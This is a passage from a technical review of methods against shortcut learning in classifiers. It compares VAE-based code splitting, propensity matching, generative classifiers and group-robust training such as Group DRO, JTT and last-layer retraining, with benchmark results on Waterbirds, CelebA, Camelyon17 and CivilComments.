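Matching on the score, unlike splitting the code, does not require finding the colour dimension. A VAE may mix colour and slant across its dimensions, as the theorem of Locatello and colleagues implies, but the probability of a class given the code stays the same under any invertible mixing. The code must still leave out the core feature, or the matching will balance that as well.

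Exact matches are rare, and the algorithm always returns the closest example it can find. In a fully correlated dataset, it would pair red digits with green ones and preserve the shortcut. Checking the score differences between paired examples, or looking at a few dozen pairs, would reveal this.

### What the theorems guarantee

Data are balanced when all classes are equally common and the label is independent of the spurious factors. Wang and colleagues' first theorem is that the best possible classifier for balanced data is minimax optimal, meaning that no other classifier has a lower loss in its own worst environment.

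The proof compares classifiers with random guessing. The classifier for balanced data never has a higher loss than guessing in any environment. The main assumption is that a classifier fitted to correlated data always does worse than guessing in some other environment. ColoredMNIST satisfies this assumption because the best rule for the training data is right only 10% of the time after the colours reverse.

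Waterbirds would not satisfy the theorem's assumption if the bird were always recognisable. The best possible classifier for the skewed data would then use the bird and do well everywhere, so balancing would be unnecessary. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the failures of real networks on Waterbirds, although balancing may still help with them.

The proof also assumes that the image provides separate evidence about the label and about the spurious factors. This excludes the mixed features that Puli and colleagues address with their penalty.

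A second theorem says when the VAE can recover the spurious factors. It extends the theory of varying priors from an earlier section, and its main requirement is the same count, with each pair of class and environment as one value of the observed variable:

classes × environments > latent dimensions × statistics per dimension

The statistics are the parameters of the prior that vary. ColoredMNIST has two classes and two training environments, so the left side is 4. Wang and colleagues fixed the variance and used three dimensions, the most the theorem allows. If the variance had varied too, they could have used only one dimension. DomainNet, a collection of drawings and photographs, has 345 classes and five training environments, so the theorem allows hundreds of dimensions, of which they used 64.

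### Results on DomainBed

DomainBed is a benchmark of seven image datasets with several environments each. The usual test trains a classifier on all but one environment and measures accuracy on the remaining one. Wang and colleagues changed only the sampling of the batches and combined it with four existing training methods. The combination with CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of a network's features similar across environments, had the highest average. The table shows the results for ERM and CORAL:

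| Datasets | ERM | ERM, balanced | CORAL | CORAL, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 51.5% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 66.6% |
| Average of the other six | 69.1% | 69.6% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| Average of all seven | 66.6% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |

The method averaged 69.7%, higher than all 20 methods in the comparison, the best of which scored 67.5%. But nearly all of its gain over plain CORAL comes from ColoredMNIST. On the other six datasets, the two differ by a tenth of a point, because losses elsewhere offset the improvements on DomainNet and OfficeHome.

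The ColoredMNIST figures are averages over three test environments. Balancing raised accuracy in the reversed-colour environment from 10.0% to 37.6% for ERM and from 9.9% to 57.2% for CORAL. The ERM classifier still did worse than guessing, so it must have continued to rely on colour.

The method worked much better with ten classes and ten colours, where ERM rose from 14.3% to 69.8%, close to the 75% limit. Ten classes allow a larger code, and Wang and colleagues used 16 dimensions instead of three. In the two-class version, each label also covers five digits, so the code has to store more of the digit's shape, which leaves little room for colour in three dimensions.

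The number of classes and environments also helps explain the weakest results. VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, has only five classes and three training environments, so the theorem allows seven dimensions, which Wang and colleagues consider too few for such varied images. Balancing lowered the accuracy of CORAL on VLCS from 78.8% to 76.4%. On RotatedMNIST, all digits in an environment have the same rotation, so rotation is already unrelated to the label and imperfect matching can only add noise.

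They recommend the method for data with many classes or environments, but medical imaging datasets often have only two classes and come from a handful of hospitals. The time needed to find the matches also grows with the square of the dataset's size, though one can do this once before training.

### Self-supervised learning

*On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to training without class labels. Many self-supervised methods make two altered copies of each image and train a network to give them similar features, which it can do by comparing backgrounds. Qiang and colleagues treat one copy as the label of the other, fit a VAE with a varying prior, and fill each batch with images whose propensity scores are close. If the backgrounds in a batch are alike, they no longer help tell the images apart.

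With SimCLR, a widely used method of this kind, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 19.2% to 24.9%, and accuracy on a ten-digit version of ColoredMNIST with changed colours rose from 12.7% to 23.5%, though both remain low. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, also rose, from 70.5% to 73.7% after the longer of two training runs. This gain suggests that the batches help in ways that have little to do with a particular shortcut. Qiang and colleagues say they have not proved that their model directly identifies the spurious variable.

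### When to reweight and when to retrain

The number of conflicting examples matters most. If there are none, reweighting can't work, and the choice is between retraining on z2 and a method such as SITAR. If there are very few, reweighting is fragile because a network can memorise them, as happened with the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss on a memorised example is close to zero, so multiplying it by 15 makes little difference. Reweighting therefore needs early stopping or strong regularisation. Puli and colleagues mention evidence that training on an equal number of examples from each group works better than weighting them, though this requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

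When there are at least a few hundred conflicting examples, reweighting is often the better choice for images with fine detail. The classifier still receives the original X-ray, so it doesn't matter if the VAE blurs a faint shadow on the lung, provided that the code captures the difference between the hospitals. Reweighting also works when the shortcut spreads over the whole image. It does no harm if some of the shortcut leaks into z2, as long as z1 alone predicts the label as well as the full shortcut does, because the weights then balance every copy of the shortcut. After training, the classifier works without the VAE.

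Retraining on z2 suits simple images whose shortcut takes little information to encode, such as coloured digits, because the VAE keeps everything the classifier needs. It also avoids the large example weights that reweighting produces when the correlation is strong.

The effective sample size and the 50 examples with the largest weights are worth checking before training on the weighted data. If most of these examples show the shortcut with a label it doesn't usually accompany, the weights are probably working as intended. If they are mainly mislabelled images or odd poses, the weights will make the classifier worse.

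## Choosing a generative model strong enough for the data

A classifier that learns from z2 can use only the information the VAE has stored there, so a weak VAE limits the classifier even when it separates core from spurious features correctly. The small convolutional VAEs used in most experiments so far are good enough for coloured digits, but photographs of birds and slides of tissue are harder to model.

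### Where a small VAE fails

Pal and colleagues trained Chroma-VAE on Waterbirds and Camelyon17 images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The Waterbirds training set had no conflicting examples. The table includes their own method, SITAR, which keeps the whole latent code and adds noise to the dimensions that correlate with the label.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Camelyon17, unseen hospitals |
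|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.8% | 23.9% | 95.6% | 81.6% |
| Chroma-VAE | 70.5% | 11.2% | 82.6% | 74.5% |
| SITAR | 57.1% | 31.0% | 95.4% | 83.3% |

On Waterbirds, all three score below chance on their worst group. One likely reason is that background information leaks into z2, since a spurious feature as large as a whole landscape is hard to keep out. Yang and colleagues had named such backgrounds as a limitation of their method.

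Leakage can't be the whole explanation, because Chroma-VAE's average accuracy of 70.5% is well above ERM's. The test set has 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds, with half of each over land and half over water. If landbirds over water were the worst group, at 11.2%, the average could not exceed 65.4%. The worst group must therefore be waterbirds, and Chroma-VAE must have classified at least 49% of the landbirds over water correctly. A classifier that followed the background would get nearly all of those wrong.

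The scores look more like those of a classifier biased towards "landbird". Always answering "landbird" would give 77.8% average accuracy and 0% on waterbirds. Nearest neighbours would show this bias if z2 held little information about the bird, because landbirds make up 77% of the training images and a vote among 67 uninformative neighbours (the square root of 4,555) would nearly always favour them. The bird also covers only part of a small picture, so drawing it accurately does little to lower the VAE's loss. Accuracy for each of the four groups would show how much of the failure comes from leakage and how much from lost detail.

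The loss of detail is easier to see on Camelyon17, where Chroma-VAE is 13 points less accurate than ERM even on new images from the training hospitals. Relying on the hospital's staining would do little harm on those images. At unseen hospitals, Chroma-VAE's accuracy drops by 8 points and ERM's by 14. The classifier on z2 may depend less on the hospital, but it detects tumours too poorly for this to help. As with the chest X-rays, either the VAE lost the fine detail or the core feature went into z1.

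SITAR doesn't lose this accuracy, probably because its label loss trains the entire encoder. The encoder can then store signs of a tumour even if they barely improve the reconstruction. In Chroma-VAE, only the reconstruction loss trains z2 to store them. But SITAR beats ERM at unseen hospitals by only 1.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points across SITAR's runs.

A stronger encoder alone is not enough. Chroma-VAE had low average accuracy on the chest X-rays even though Yang and colleagues used a DenseNet, a large image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, as the encoder. They paired it with a small decoder. Since z2 keeps the information that lowers the reconstruction loss, better accuracy probably requires a better decoder or a different reconstruction target.

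### A VAE on pretrained features

One such target is the output of a pretrained image network. Pal and colleagues used a ResNet-50, which summarises a 224 × 224 photograph in 2,048 numbers. A small VAE compresses these numbers into a 512-dimensional code and reconstructs them from it. The rest of SITAR stays the same.

This should help because a network trained to recognise objects has discarded much of the detail that a pixel decoder must reproduce, such as the position of every leaf. The bird may also make up a larger share of the features than of the pixels.

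One drawback is that the decoder now produces feature vectors, so partial reconstructions and latent traversals no longer give pictures that a person can inspect, though probes still work. The pretrained network may also have discarded the core feature, a particular risk with medical images that look nothing like its training photographs.

If the reconstruction loss also trains the image network that produces its target, the network can lower the loss by producing simpler features. A low reconstruction error then no longer shows that the code has kept the core feature. Freezing the network avoids this problem. Pal and colleagues call the network frozen in one passage, but elsewhere they say that they fine-tuned it together with the VAE.

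The results are much better than those on pixels:

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| JTT | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| SITAR | 93.1% | 87.3% | 92.9% | 81.1% |

BAR is a set of photographs of six human activities, each usually shown against its own kind of background. SITAR scored 71.7% on it, compared with 68.5% for JTT and 60.5% for ERM. Pal and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers.

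SITAR's accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds rose from 31.0% with pixels to 87.3% with features, but the rise may not be due to the features. The feature runs used the standard training sets, which contain conflicting examples, and the pixel runs did not. Pal and colleagues warn that the two settings are not directly comparable, but elsewhere they cite the 87.3% as confirmation that the trouble on Waterbirds lay in separating core from spurious features in pixel space. The comparison can't confirm that, because the feature runs introduced larger images, data augmentation, pretraining and 240 conflicting examples together.

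The same changes raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 49 points, compared with 56 for SITAR, so most of the improvement needs no special treatment of the shortcut. Removing the 240 conflicting images and repeating the feature runs would show what SITAR adds without them. Testing Chroma-VAE on the same features would also be useful, since Pal and colleagues did not run it there.

Other methods split pretrained features without a VAE. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) starts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and decomposes its image features into separate concepts. The method uses text descriptions of the target and the background to help identify the spurious concepts, then removes them. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife camera photographs, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%. CLIP classified both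 datasets without being trained on them, so the method corrected a bias CLIP already had rather than one a new classifier had learned.

A sparse autoencoder represents each of a network's internal activations with a few active dimensions out of many thousands. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a new way to train sparse autoencoders and evaluates it with a test that resembles the Chroma-VAE procedure. A classifier learns to predict a person's profession from the autoencoder's code, using text in which profession correlates with gender. The test then sets the dimensions that encode gender to zero and measures accuracy on balanced data. On Pythia, a small language model, the new training method scored higher than the standard one at every level of sparsity. Unlike Chroma-VAE, this test requires someone to name the spurious feature in advance.

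### Classifying by likelihood

A different approach leaves the code unsplit and uses the generative model itself as the classifier. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, train a model of what the inputs of each class look like, p(x | y), and choose the class with

ŷ = argmax over y of p(x | y) × p(y)

An ordinary classifier, which models p(y | x) directly, is called discriminative.

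For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. It does not give p(x | y) directly, but its error at predicting the noise is a usable substitute:

log p(x | y) ≈ −E‖ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε‖², up to scaling and a constant

Here ε is random noise, xₜ is the image with that noise mixed in, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise when it receives the label y. To classify an image with two possible labels:

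1. Draw 100 random noise samples and add each to the image.
2. For each label, let the network estimate the noise in all 100 noisy images.
3. Choose the label with the lower average error.

This takes 200 passes through a network of 395 million parameters, whereas a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters needs one pass. Li and colleagues say this is currently too much computation to be practical.

This system still uses a VAE, but only to compress images before the diffusion model processes them. The VAE turns a 256 × 256 colour image into a grid of 4,096 numbers, compared with 128 in Yang and colleagues' latent code for CelebA.

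For text, they use an autoregressive model, which predicts each token (a word or part of one) from those before it. A special token for the class comes first, and the log-probability of the text is a sum over its tokens:

log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

Li and colleagues expect a generative model to help because a discriminative classifier can stop learning too early. If the background of a bird photo is enough for the classifier to give the right label 99% probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that label's score has a magnitude of only 0.01, so the image contributes almost nothing to learning about the bird. A generative model still has to account for the bird because it is trained to model the whole image.

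They measured the gradients on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. In the discriminative model, the gradients from the majority group soon vanished, and those from the minority group declined later. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients, which rose slightly during training. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show that the gradients caused the better accuracy.

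The benchmark results are strong. The table shows worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it shows accuracy at an unseen hospital. All the classifiers started from random weights, and model selection did not use group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | Best other discriminative method | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
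| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The most useful comparison is on Camelyon17. On data like the training set, the diffusion classifier was 98.3% accurate, while Pal and colleagues got 82.6% with Chroma-VAE. A strong enough generative model can therefore capture the signs of a tumour.

On CelebA, the lead over a discriminative classifier with balanced classes is only half a point. The large lead on Waterbirds depends partly on training from scratch, since ERM with a pretrained network scored 72.6% in Pal and colleagues' table. It also depends on the pretrained VAE that compresses the images. When Li and colleagues replaced this VAE with a linear compression fitted to each dataset, the Waterbirds score fell to 61.7%, still nearly twice the best discriminative method's score, while the Camelyon17 score rose to 93.8%.

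Model size alone doesn't explain the difference. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and one diffusion model did better on data from the unseen hospital than another 5.5 times as large.

### When modelling every feature helps

If a generative model matched the training distribution exactly, Bayes' rule would give the same predictions as the best possible discriminative classifier. On ColoredMNIST, both would predict the label from colour and be right 10% of the time after the colours reverse. Any advantage of the generative model must therefore come from how the two kinds of model learn from limited data.

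Li and colleagues study this with artificial data. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input has three parts:

- a core feature, normally distributed around y with standard deviation σ
- a spurious feature, equal to B × y with probability 0.9 and −B × y otherwise
- about a thousand dimensions of pure noise

They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance matrix. With σ = 0.15, LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature after only 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. When they raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression, both on data like the training set and on the minority groups.

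With unlimited data, LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. This weight is 2/σ² for the core feature and 1.6B / 0.36B² for the spurious feature. Since the spurious feature's value is ±B, it contributes ±4.4 to the score regardless of B, and a larger or brighter shortcut has no more influence than a faint one. This does not hold for logistic regression when data are scarce and the classes are separable, because it then maximizes the margin, and a large B widens the margin.

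The correct contribution of the spurious feature is only ±ln 9 ≈ ±2.2. LDA gives it twice that because it treats a feature with two values as a Gaussian. Whether this matters depends on the core feature:

| σ of the core feature | Contribution of a typical core value | LDA, errors on conflicting examples | Best rule, errors on conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | About 0% | About 0% |
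| 0.6 | 5.6 | 37% | 16% |

LDA therefore favours features that are consistent within each class. This helps when the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut, as the bird is in Waterbirds, but fails when the shortcut is more consistent, as in ColoredMNIST.

Li and colleagues also varied B and the amount of noise with 32 training examples. With a lot of noise, logistic regression overfitted, and LDA did better both on data like the training set and on the minority groups. With little noise, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression did better on data like the training set and LDA did better on the minority groups. They assigned the real benchmarks to these regions only after seeing the results, so we cannot yet use the analysis to choose the kind of classifier in advance.

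### Why the class-conditional VAE failed

Yang and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2022, that a generative model alone does not prevent shortcut learning. Part of their evidence is compatible with the later results. On ColoredMNIST, they trained a VAE together with a classifier on its entire code, and the classifier scored 13.2% on reversed colours, no better than ERM. Such a model learns p(x) and p(y | x), not p(x | y). Li and colleagues tried the same combination on CivilComments and also found no benefit. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with the extra objective and 35.7% without it.

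The real conflict is over a class-conditional VAE, which classifies by p(x | y), as the diffusion model does. Yang and colleagues tested one on the hair-colour task with the blue square. When only the non-blond faces had the square, the VAE scored 3.95%, slightly below ERM and far below the classifier on z2.

One difference is the strength of the model. The class-conditional VAE scored only 61.2% on faces without squares, much less than it would get by always predicting "not blond". Its likelihoods evidently carried little information about hair colour, so its poor result with the square is unsurprising. The experiment is weak evidence about generative models that fit the images well.

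The training data probably matter just as much. In Waterbirds, about 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds appear over land. With an accurate model of each class, a land background would favour "landbird" by at most ln 19 ≈ 2.9 nats, which clear evidence from the bird can outweigh. In the blue-square data, no "not blond" face has a square, so the training set doesn't limit how improbable the square can be under that class. A very accurate model might give it a probability close to zero, and evidence from the hair would then have to outweigh a very large penalty.

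By the same argument, a diffusion classifier may lose its advantage on a fully correlated training set. A waterbird over land would be improbable under both classes, and the prediction would depend on whether the bird or the background departs further from what the model learned. The background covers more of the picture, so it could decide the prediction. The Waterbirds and CelebA training sets that Li and colleagues used contain examples that break the correlation, so their results don't show whether this happens.

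### What changes when the architecture is fixed

A diffusion model and a ResNet differ in much more than their objectives. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the effect of the objective in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a study from Amazon. They compare two networks with the same depth, width and training procedure on artificial data similar to Li and colleagues'. The discriminative network has 17,410 parameters. The generative one, a MADE, has 18,440 and predicts each input dimension from the label and the dimensions before it.

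The discriminative network had better overall and worst-group accuracy at every amount of training data. As noise dimensions were added, the MADE fell to nearly random guessing, while the discriminative network lost little. Two small transformers with a shared design gave the same ranking. Kasa and colleagues conclude that generative classification is not inherently protected against shortcuts. They also object to comparing LDA with logistic regression, because LDA has an exact solution and assumptions that suit Gaussian data, so the fitting method changes along with the objective.

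The objection is fair, but their own comparison also favours one side, the discriminative network. Within a class, the spurious feature has two clusters, one with 90% of the examples and one with 10%. The MADE describes each dimension with a single Gaussian, which can't represent two clusters, while nothing comparable prevents the discriminative network from learning the right boundary. The two models are therefore not equally able to fit the data, even though they have the same number of parameters. The experiment does show that a generative classifier with the wrong assumptions can be worse than ERM.

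In an experiment on text, Kasa and colleagues rewrote film reviews so that 90% of the positive ones were in Gen Z slang and 90% of the negative ones in Shakespearean English. Worst-group accuracy was near zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2 and about 27% for a discriminative one based on BERT. The two models differ in architecture and pretraining, so Kasa and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence.

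On CivilComments, the two studies disagree directly. Li and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and got a worst-group accuracy of 61.4% for the generative model and 35.7% for the discriminative one. Kasa and colleagues, who trained three sizes from scratch, got these figures:

| Model size | BERT, discriminative | GPT-2, generative |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million parameters | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| 30.3 million | 43.3% | 27.1% |
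| 120.4 million | 42.2% | 36.7% |

The model probably scored 0.0% because it called every comment "not toxic", rather than because of shortcuts. Its accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 score was 0.833. If 88.6% of comments are not toxic, a classifier that always answers "not toxic" would have almost exactly this F1 score, and it would be wrong about every toxic comment from every group.

Li and colleagues' result may reflect the opposite tendency. Their text classifier picks the class token under which the comment is most probable. This treats toxic comments as no rarer than others, so the classifier should predict "toxic" more often, which raises accuracy on groups of toxic comments but lowers it overall. Its accuracy on data like the training set was indeed lower, at 79.8% against 91.4% for the discriminative model. Neither study separates reliance on a shortcut from a general tendency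 to predict "toxic". Comparing the models at the same rate of "toxic" predictions would be a fairer test.

### Which model to try first

A small VAE still takes the least compute. If a classifier trained on the VAE's whole latent code is clearly less accurate than an ERM classifier on data like the training set, the next option to try for ordinary photographs is a VAE on frozen pretrained features.

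A diffusion classifier is worth the extra computation mainly when fine detail matters, the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut, and the training set contains conflicting examples. Generating images for each class also lets researchers check what the model associates with that class. On CelebA, Li and colleagues generated images from the same starting noise at successive stages of training, and the picture for "blond" gradually turned into a blond man. This suggests that the model was relying less on the link between hair colour and gender.

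## Comparing the results with group-robust training

Someone who has identified conflicting examples may not need a generative model. Group-robust training keeps an ordinary image network and changes how much each group of examples counts. Published comparisons with split codes need careful interpretation because the methods use different labels and most group-robust methods fail without conflicting examples.

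### Training for the worst group

Group DRO replaces ERM's average over all examples with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss over the examples in group g. An equivalent form gives each group a weight q_g, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1:

minimise over θ: max over q of Σ q_g × L_g(θ)

The weighted loss is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. After each batch, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. A group that the classifier keeps getting wrong therefore gets more and more weight.

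Like reweighting, Group DRO does little once a large network has memorised its training images. Sagawa and colleagues got gains of 10 to 40 points in worst-group accuracy only after they stopped training early or penalised large weights more than usual. Nguyen (2022) adds in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that Group DRO needs a group label for every training image and can overfit the small groups.

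Balancing the groups is simpler and needs the same labels. One can discard images from the larger groups until all are the same size, draw the smaller groups more often, or give them more weight in the loss. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) studies these three ways of balancing classes instead, which requires no group labels. But balancing classes only partly corrects the imbalance between groups. If one cuts the landbirds in Waterbirds to 1,113 to match the waterbirds, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% to 2.5% of the images, but the background still matches the bird in 95% of them.

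### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT) looks for conflicting examples without group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes labelling the groups of a whole training set as extremely expensive and uses such labels only on a much smaller validation set. JTT gives more weight to the images that a first, briefly trained classifier got wrong. The idea is that a classifier learns the shortcut early, so its mistakes are mostly conflicting examples. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how far this holds, for a method of their own that also starts from a first model's mistakes. Suppose the shortcut matches the label in a share ρ of the images, and the first model follows the shortcut except in a share ε of cases. The share of conflicting examples among the mistakes is then

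(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 95% and ε = 2%, this is 72%, although conflicting examples make up only 5% of the data.

The same quantities show why JTT is sensitive to its settings. With ε = 2%, each mistake needs 31 times the normal weight before conflicting examples count as much in total as the others. With ε = 5%, half of the mistakes are ordinary images, and no weight is large enough. A first model that trains for too long memorises the conflicting examples and stops getting them wrong. Yang and colleagues tried 1 to 10 epochs for the first model and weights from 2 to 100. The group labels on the validation set are for choosing among such settings.

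A classifier's apparent mistakes can also be due to wrong labels. Pal and colleagues trained on a version of ColoredMNIST in which colour had no relation to the label, so there was no shortcut to remove. ERM scored 73.8%, close to the 75% limit, and JTT scored 56.3%. On this dataset, the examples that a good digit classifier gets wrong are mainly those with flipped labels, and JTT then gives those examples more weight.

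Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased towards whatever is easy to learn, and its loss on each image sets that image's weight in training the other. Training uses no group labels, but tuning for the worst group requires them on a validation set. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, when colour matched the label 90% of the time, LfF scored 69.6% on reversed colours, compared with 61.2% for JTT and 71.5% for SITAR. *Just Train Twice* argues against alternating training between the two networks because it tends to be unstable.

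### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining changes even less. One trains a network by ERM, freezes everything except the final linear layer, and fits a new final layer on held-out images. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), the held-out set contains the same number of images from each group, so DFR needs group labels only for that set.

The balanced retraining set still needs examples whose core and spurious features conflict, and these can be scarce. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 11 waterbirds on land, so a set balanced across the four groups has only about 44 images. Some published results come from retraining on the validation set instead, which is better balanced.

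| Method | Group labels for training images | Group labels for held-out images | Conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All | For tuning | In the training set |
| Group balancing | All | For tuning | In the training set |
| JTT | None | For tuning | In the training set |
| LfF | None | For tuning | In the training set |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | None | For retraining | In the held-out set |
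| Chroma-VAE | None | Optional | Not needed |

Hill and colleagues' measurements did not support their first explanation of why retraining one layer is enough. They had suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point. The majority group would dominate that point, and new images, whose features have not collapsed, would give the last layer a fairer start. But the features of the training images had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

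The balance of the held-out set explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the two stages, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and lowered it when the held-out set was less balanced. A last layer retrained at a given balance scored about as well as a whole network trained at that balance, and the two scores had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

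Hill and colleagues show that some variants that seem to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out image a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct label. If p is 99% when the shortcut agrees with the label and 1% when it conflicts, γ = 3 makes each conflicting image count about 19 times as much as each agreeing one, which is the ratio needed to cancel a 95% correlation.

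These results seriously challenge the use of a VAE. If retraining one layer does as well as training the whole network on balanced data, the ERM features must already contain the core feature, and the problem is how the last layer uses them. Recovering the bird or the hair then doesn't require reconstructing the image. Pretraining on ImageNet can't be the whole explanation, because Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained networks from random weights on six datasets, most with a 95% correlation, and DFR beat ERM on all of them.

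One weakness of ERM features, as of split codes, is that a single feature often responds to both the core and the spurious property. Chew and Wang measured this on images that combine a photograph of an object (the core half) with a digit (the spurious half). They replaced one half of the image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The core half accounted for 70% of the total change with ERM and 82% after last-layer retraining, compared with 96% for a network trained without the correlation.

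The mixing happens late in the network, when it averages features over all positions in the image. At any one position, a feature usually responds to only one of the two halves. Chew and Wang replace the average with an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each position, and retrain it together with the last layer. This raised the core half's share to 95%. On coloured digits, where the shortcut covers the same pixels as the core feature, the module did no better than DFR. A split code has its clearest success on images of this kind.

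The challenge also depends on the training set. Hill and colleagues note that last-layer retraining works only if ERM has learned the core feature, and training on fully correlated data does little to make a network learn it. When Yang and colleagues decoded images from the hidden layer of an ERM classifier, the blue square was sharp but the faces were not.

### Results without conflicting examples

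Yang and colleagues' main comparison favours Chroma-VAE by a wide margin. Every training set except the X-rays was fully correlated.

| Task (shortcut) | ERM, average / worst group | JTT, average / worst group | Chroma-VAE, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour (gender) | 64.2% / 29.4% | 65.3% / 28.3% | 82.0% / 54.4% |
| CelebA attractiveness (smile) | 62.5% / 21.5% | 64.7% / 30.0% | 66.9% / 53.1% |
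| Dominoes (digit) | 50.4% / 0.61% | 50.6% / 0.81% | 78.5% / 73.8% |
| Chest X-rays (source) | 85.0% / 10.3% | 64.2% / 52.3% | 59.9% / 57.8% |

The result on the dominoes is the most convincing. ERM and JTT follow the digit almost perfectly, so their accuracy is about 50% on average and nearly 0% on the worst group. Chroma-VAE, in contrast, recognises the garment in most images of every group.

The other results look weaker when compared with random guessing, which would score 50% on every group of a two-class task. Chroma-VAE's worst-group accuracy is only 3 to 8 points higher than that on both CelebA tasks and the X-rays. Its high average accuracy on hair colour shows that the classifier has learned something useful about most groups. On the X-rays, its lead over JTT means little because it hardly detects pneumonia.

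JTT's failure on the fully correlated tasks says little about its quality, since they contain no conflicting examples for it to find.

Conflicting examples may not be enough if they all come from one class. In the blue-square data, the only conflicting examples are blond faces without a square, and JTT scored 6.5% when the squares moved to the other faces. A classifier can learn from the blond faces without a square that blond hair doesn't require one, but it has no images from which to learn that a square can appear with dark hair.

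Yang and colleagues left out all methods that use group labels. This matters little for the fully correlated tasks, where each class consists of a single group, so the group labels repeat the class labels. It matters more for the X-rays, where about 2,000 of the 20,000 training images conflict with the shortcut and the source of every image is known. Group DRO, balancing and DFR were all possible there and would have been the natural comparisons.

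Pal and colleagues repeated the two CelebA tasks without conflicting examples and added their own method, SITAR, and LfF:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | JTT | LfF | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour (gender) | 27.5% | 26.3% | 25.3% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Attractiveness (smile) | 15.3% | 20.9% | 15.5% | 53.1% | 61.0% |

The Chroma-VAE scores are identical to those in the original paper and have a standard deviation of 0.00, so Pal and colleagues seem to have copied them. SITAR's lead of 4.5 and 7.9 points may therefore be partly due to differences in the networks or the data. SITAR's scores also vary by about two points between runs, and its average accuracy was slightly lower than Chroma-VAE's on both tasks. The gap between these two methods and the other three is too large for such differences or variation between runs to explain.

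The strongest result for a split code on fully correlated photographs comes from a model that uses information beyond the images and labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* that the same images and labels could define a task about birds or a task about backgrounds. They specify the task by giving their model, SupER, a single word that covers all the classes, such as "bird".

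SupER trains a VAE whose code is split into two parts, z1 and z2, and puts a classifier on each. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, produces a heatmap of the image regions that match a given word. The training loss pushes the heatmap of the z2 classifier towards those regions and that of the z1 classifier towards the rest of the image. After training, only the z2 classifier makes predictions. Unlike in Chroma-VAE, the label loss trains both parts and is not needed to divide the features between them.

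Liu and colleagues compared methods on two versions of Waterbirds, one with the usual 95% correlation and one in which two of the four groups are missing from the training set:

| Worst-group accuracy | 95% correlation | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| LfF | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |

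DFR falls from the best score to barely above ERM's. Either its held-out set also lacked the missing groups, or the network had learned too little about the birds for retraining the last layer to help. JTT and LfF still beat ERM by 15 points, perhaps because some photographs have ambiguous backgrounds that mislead the first model.

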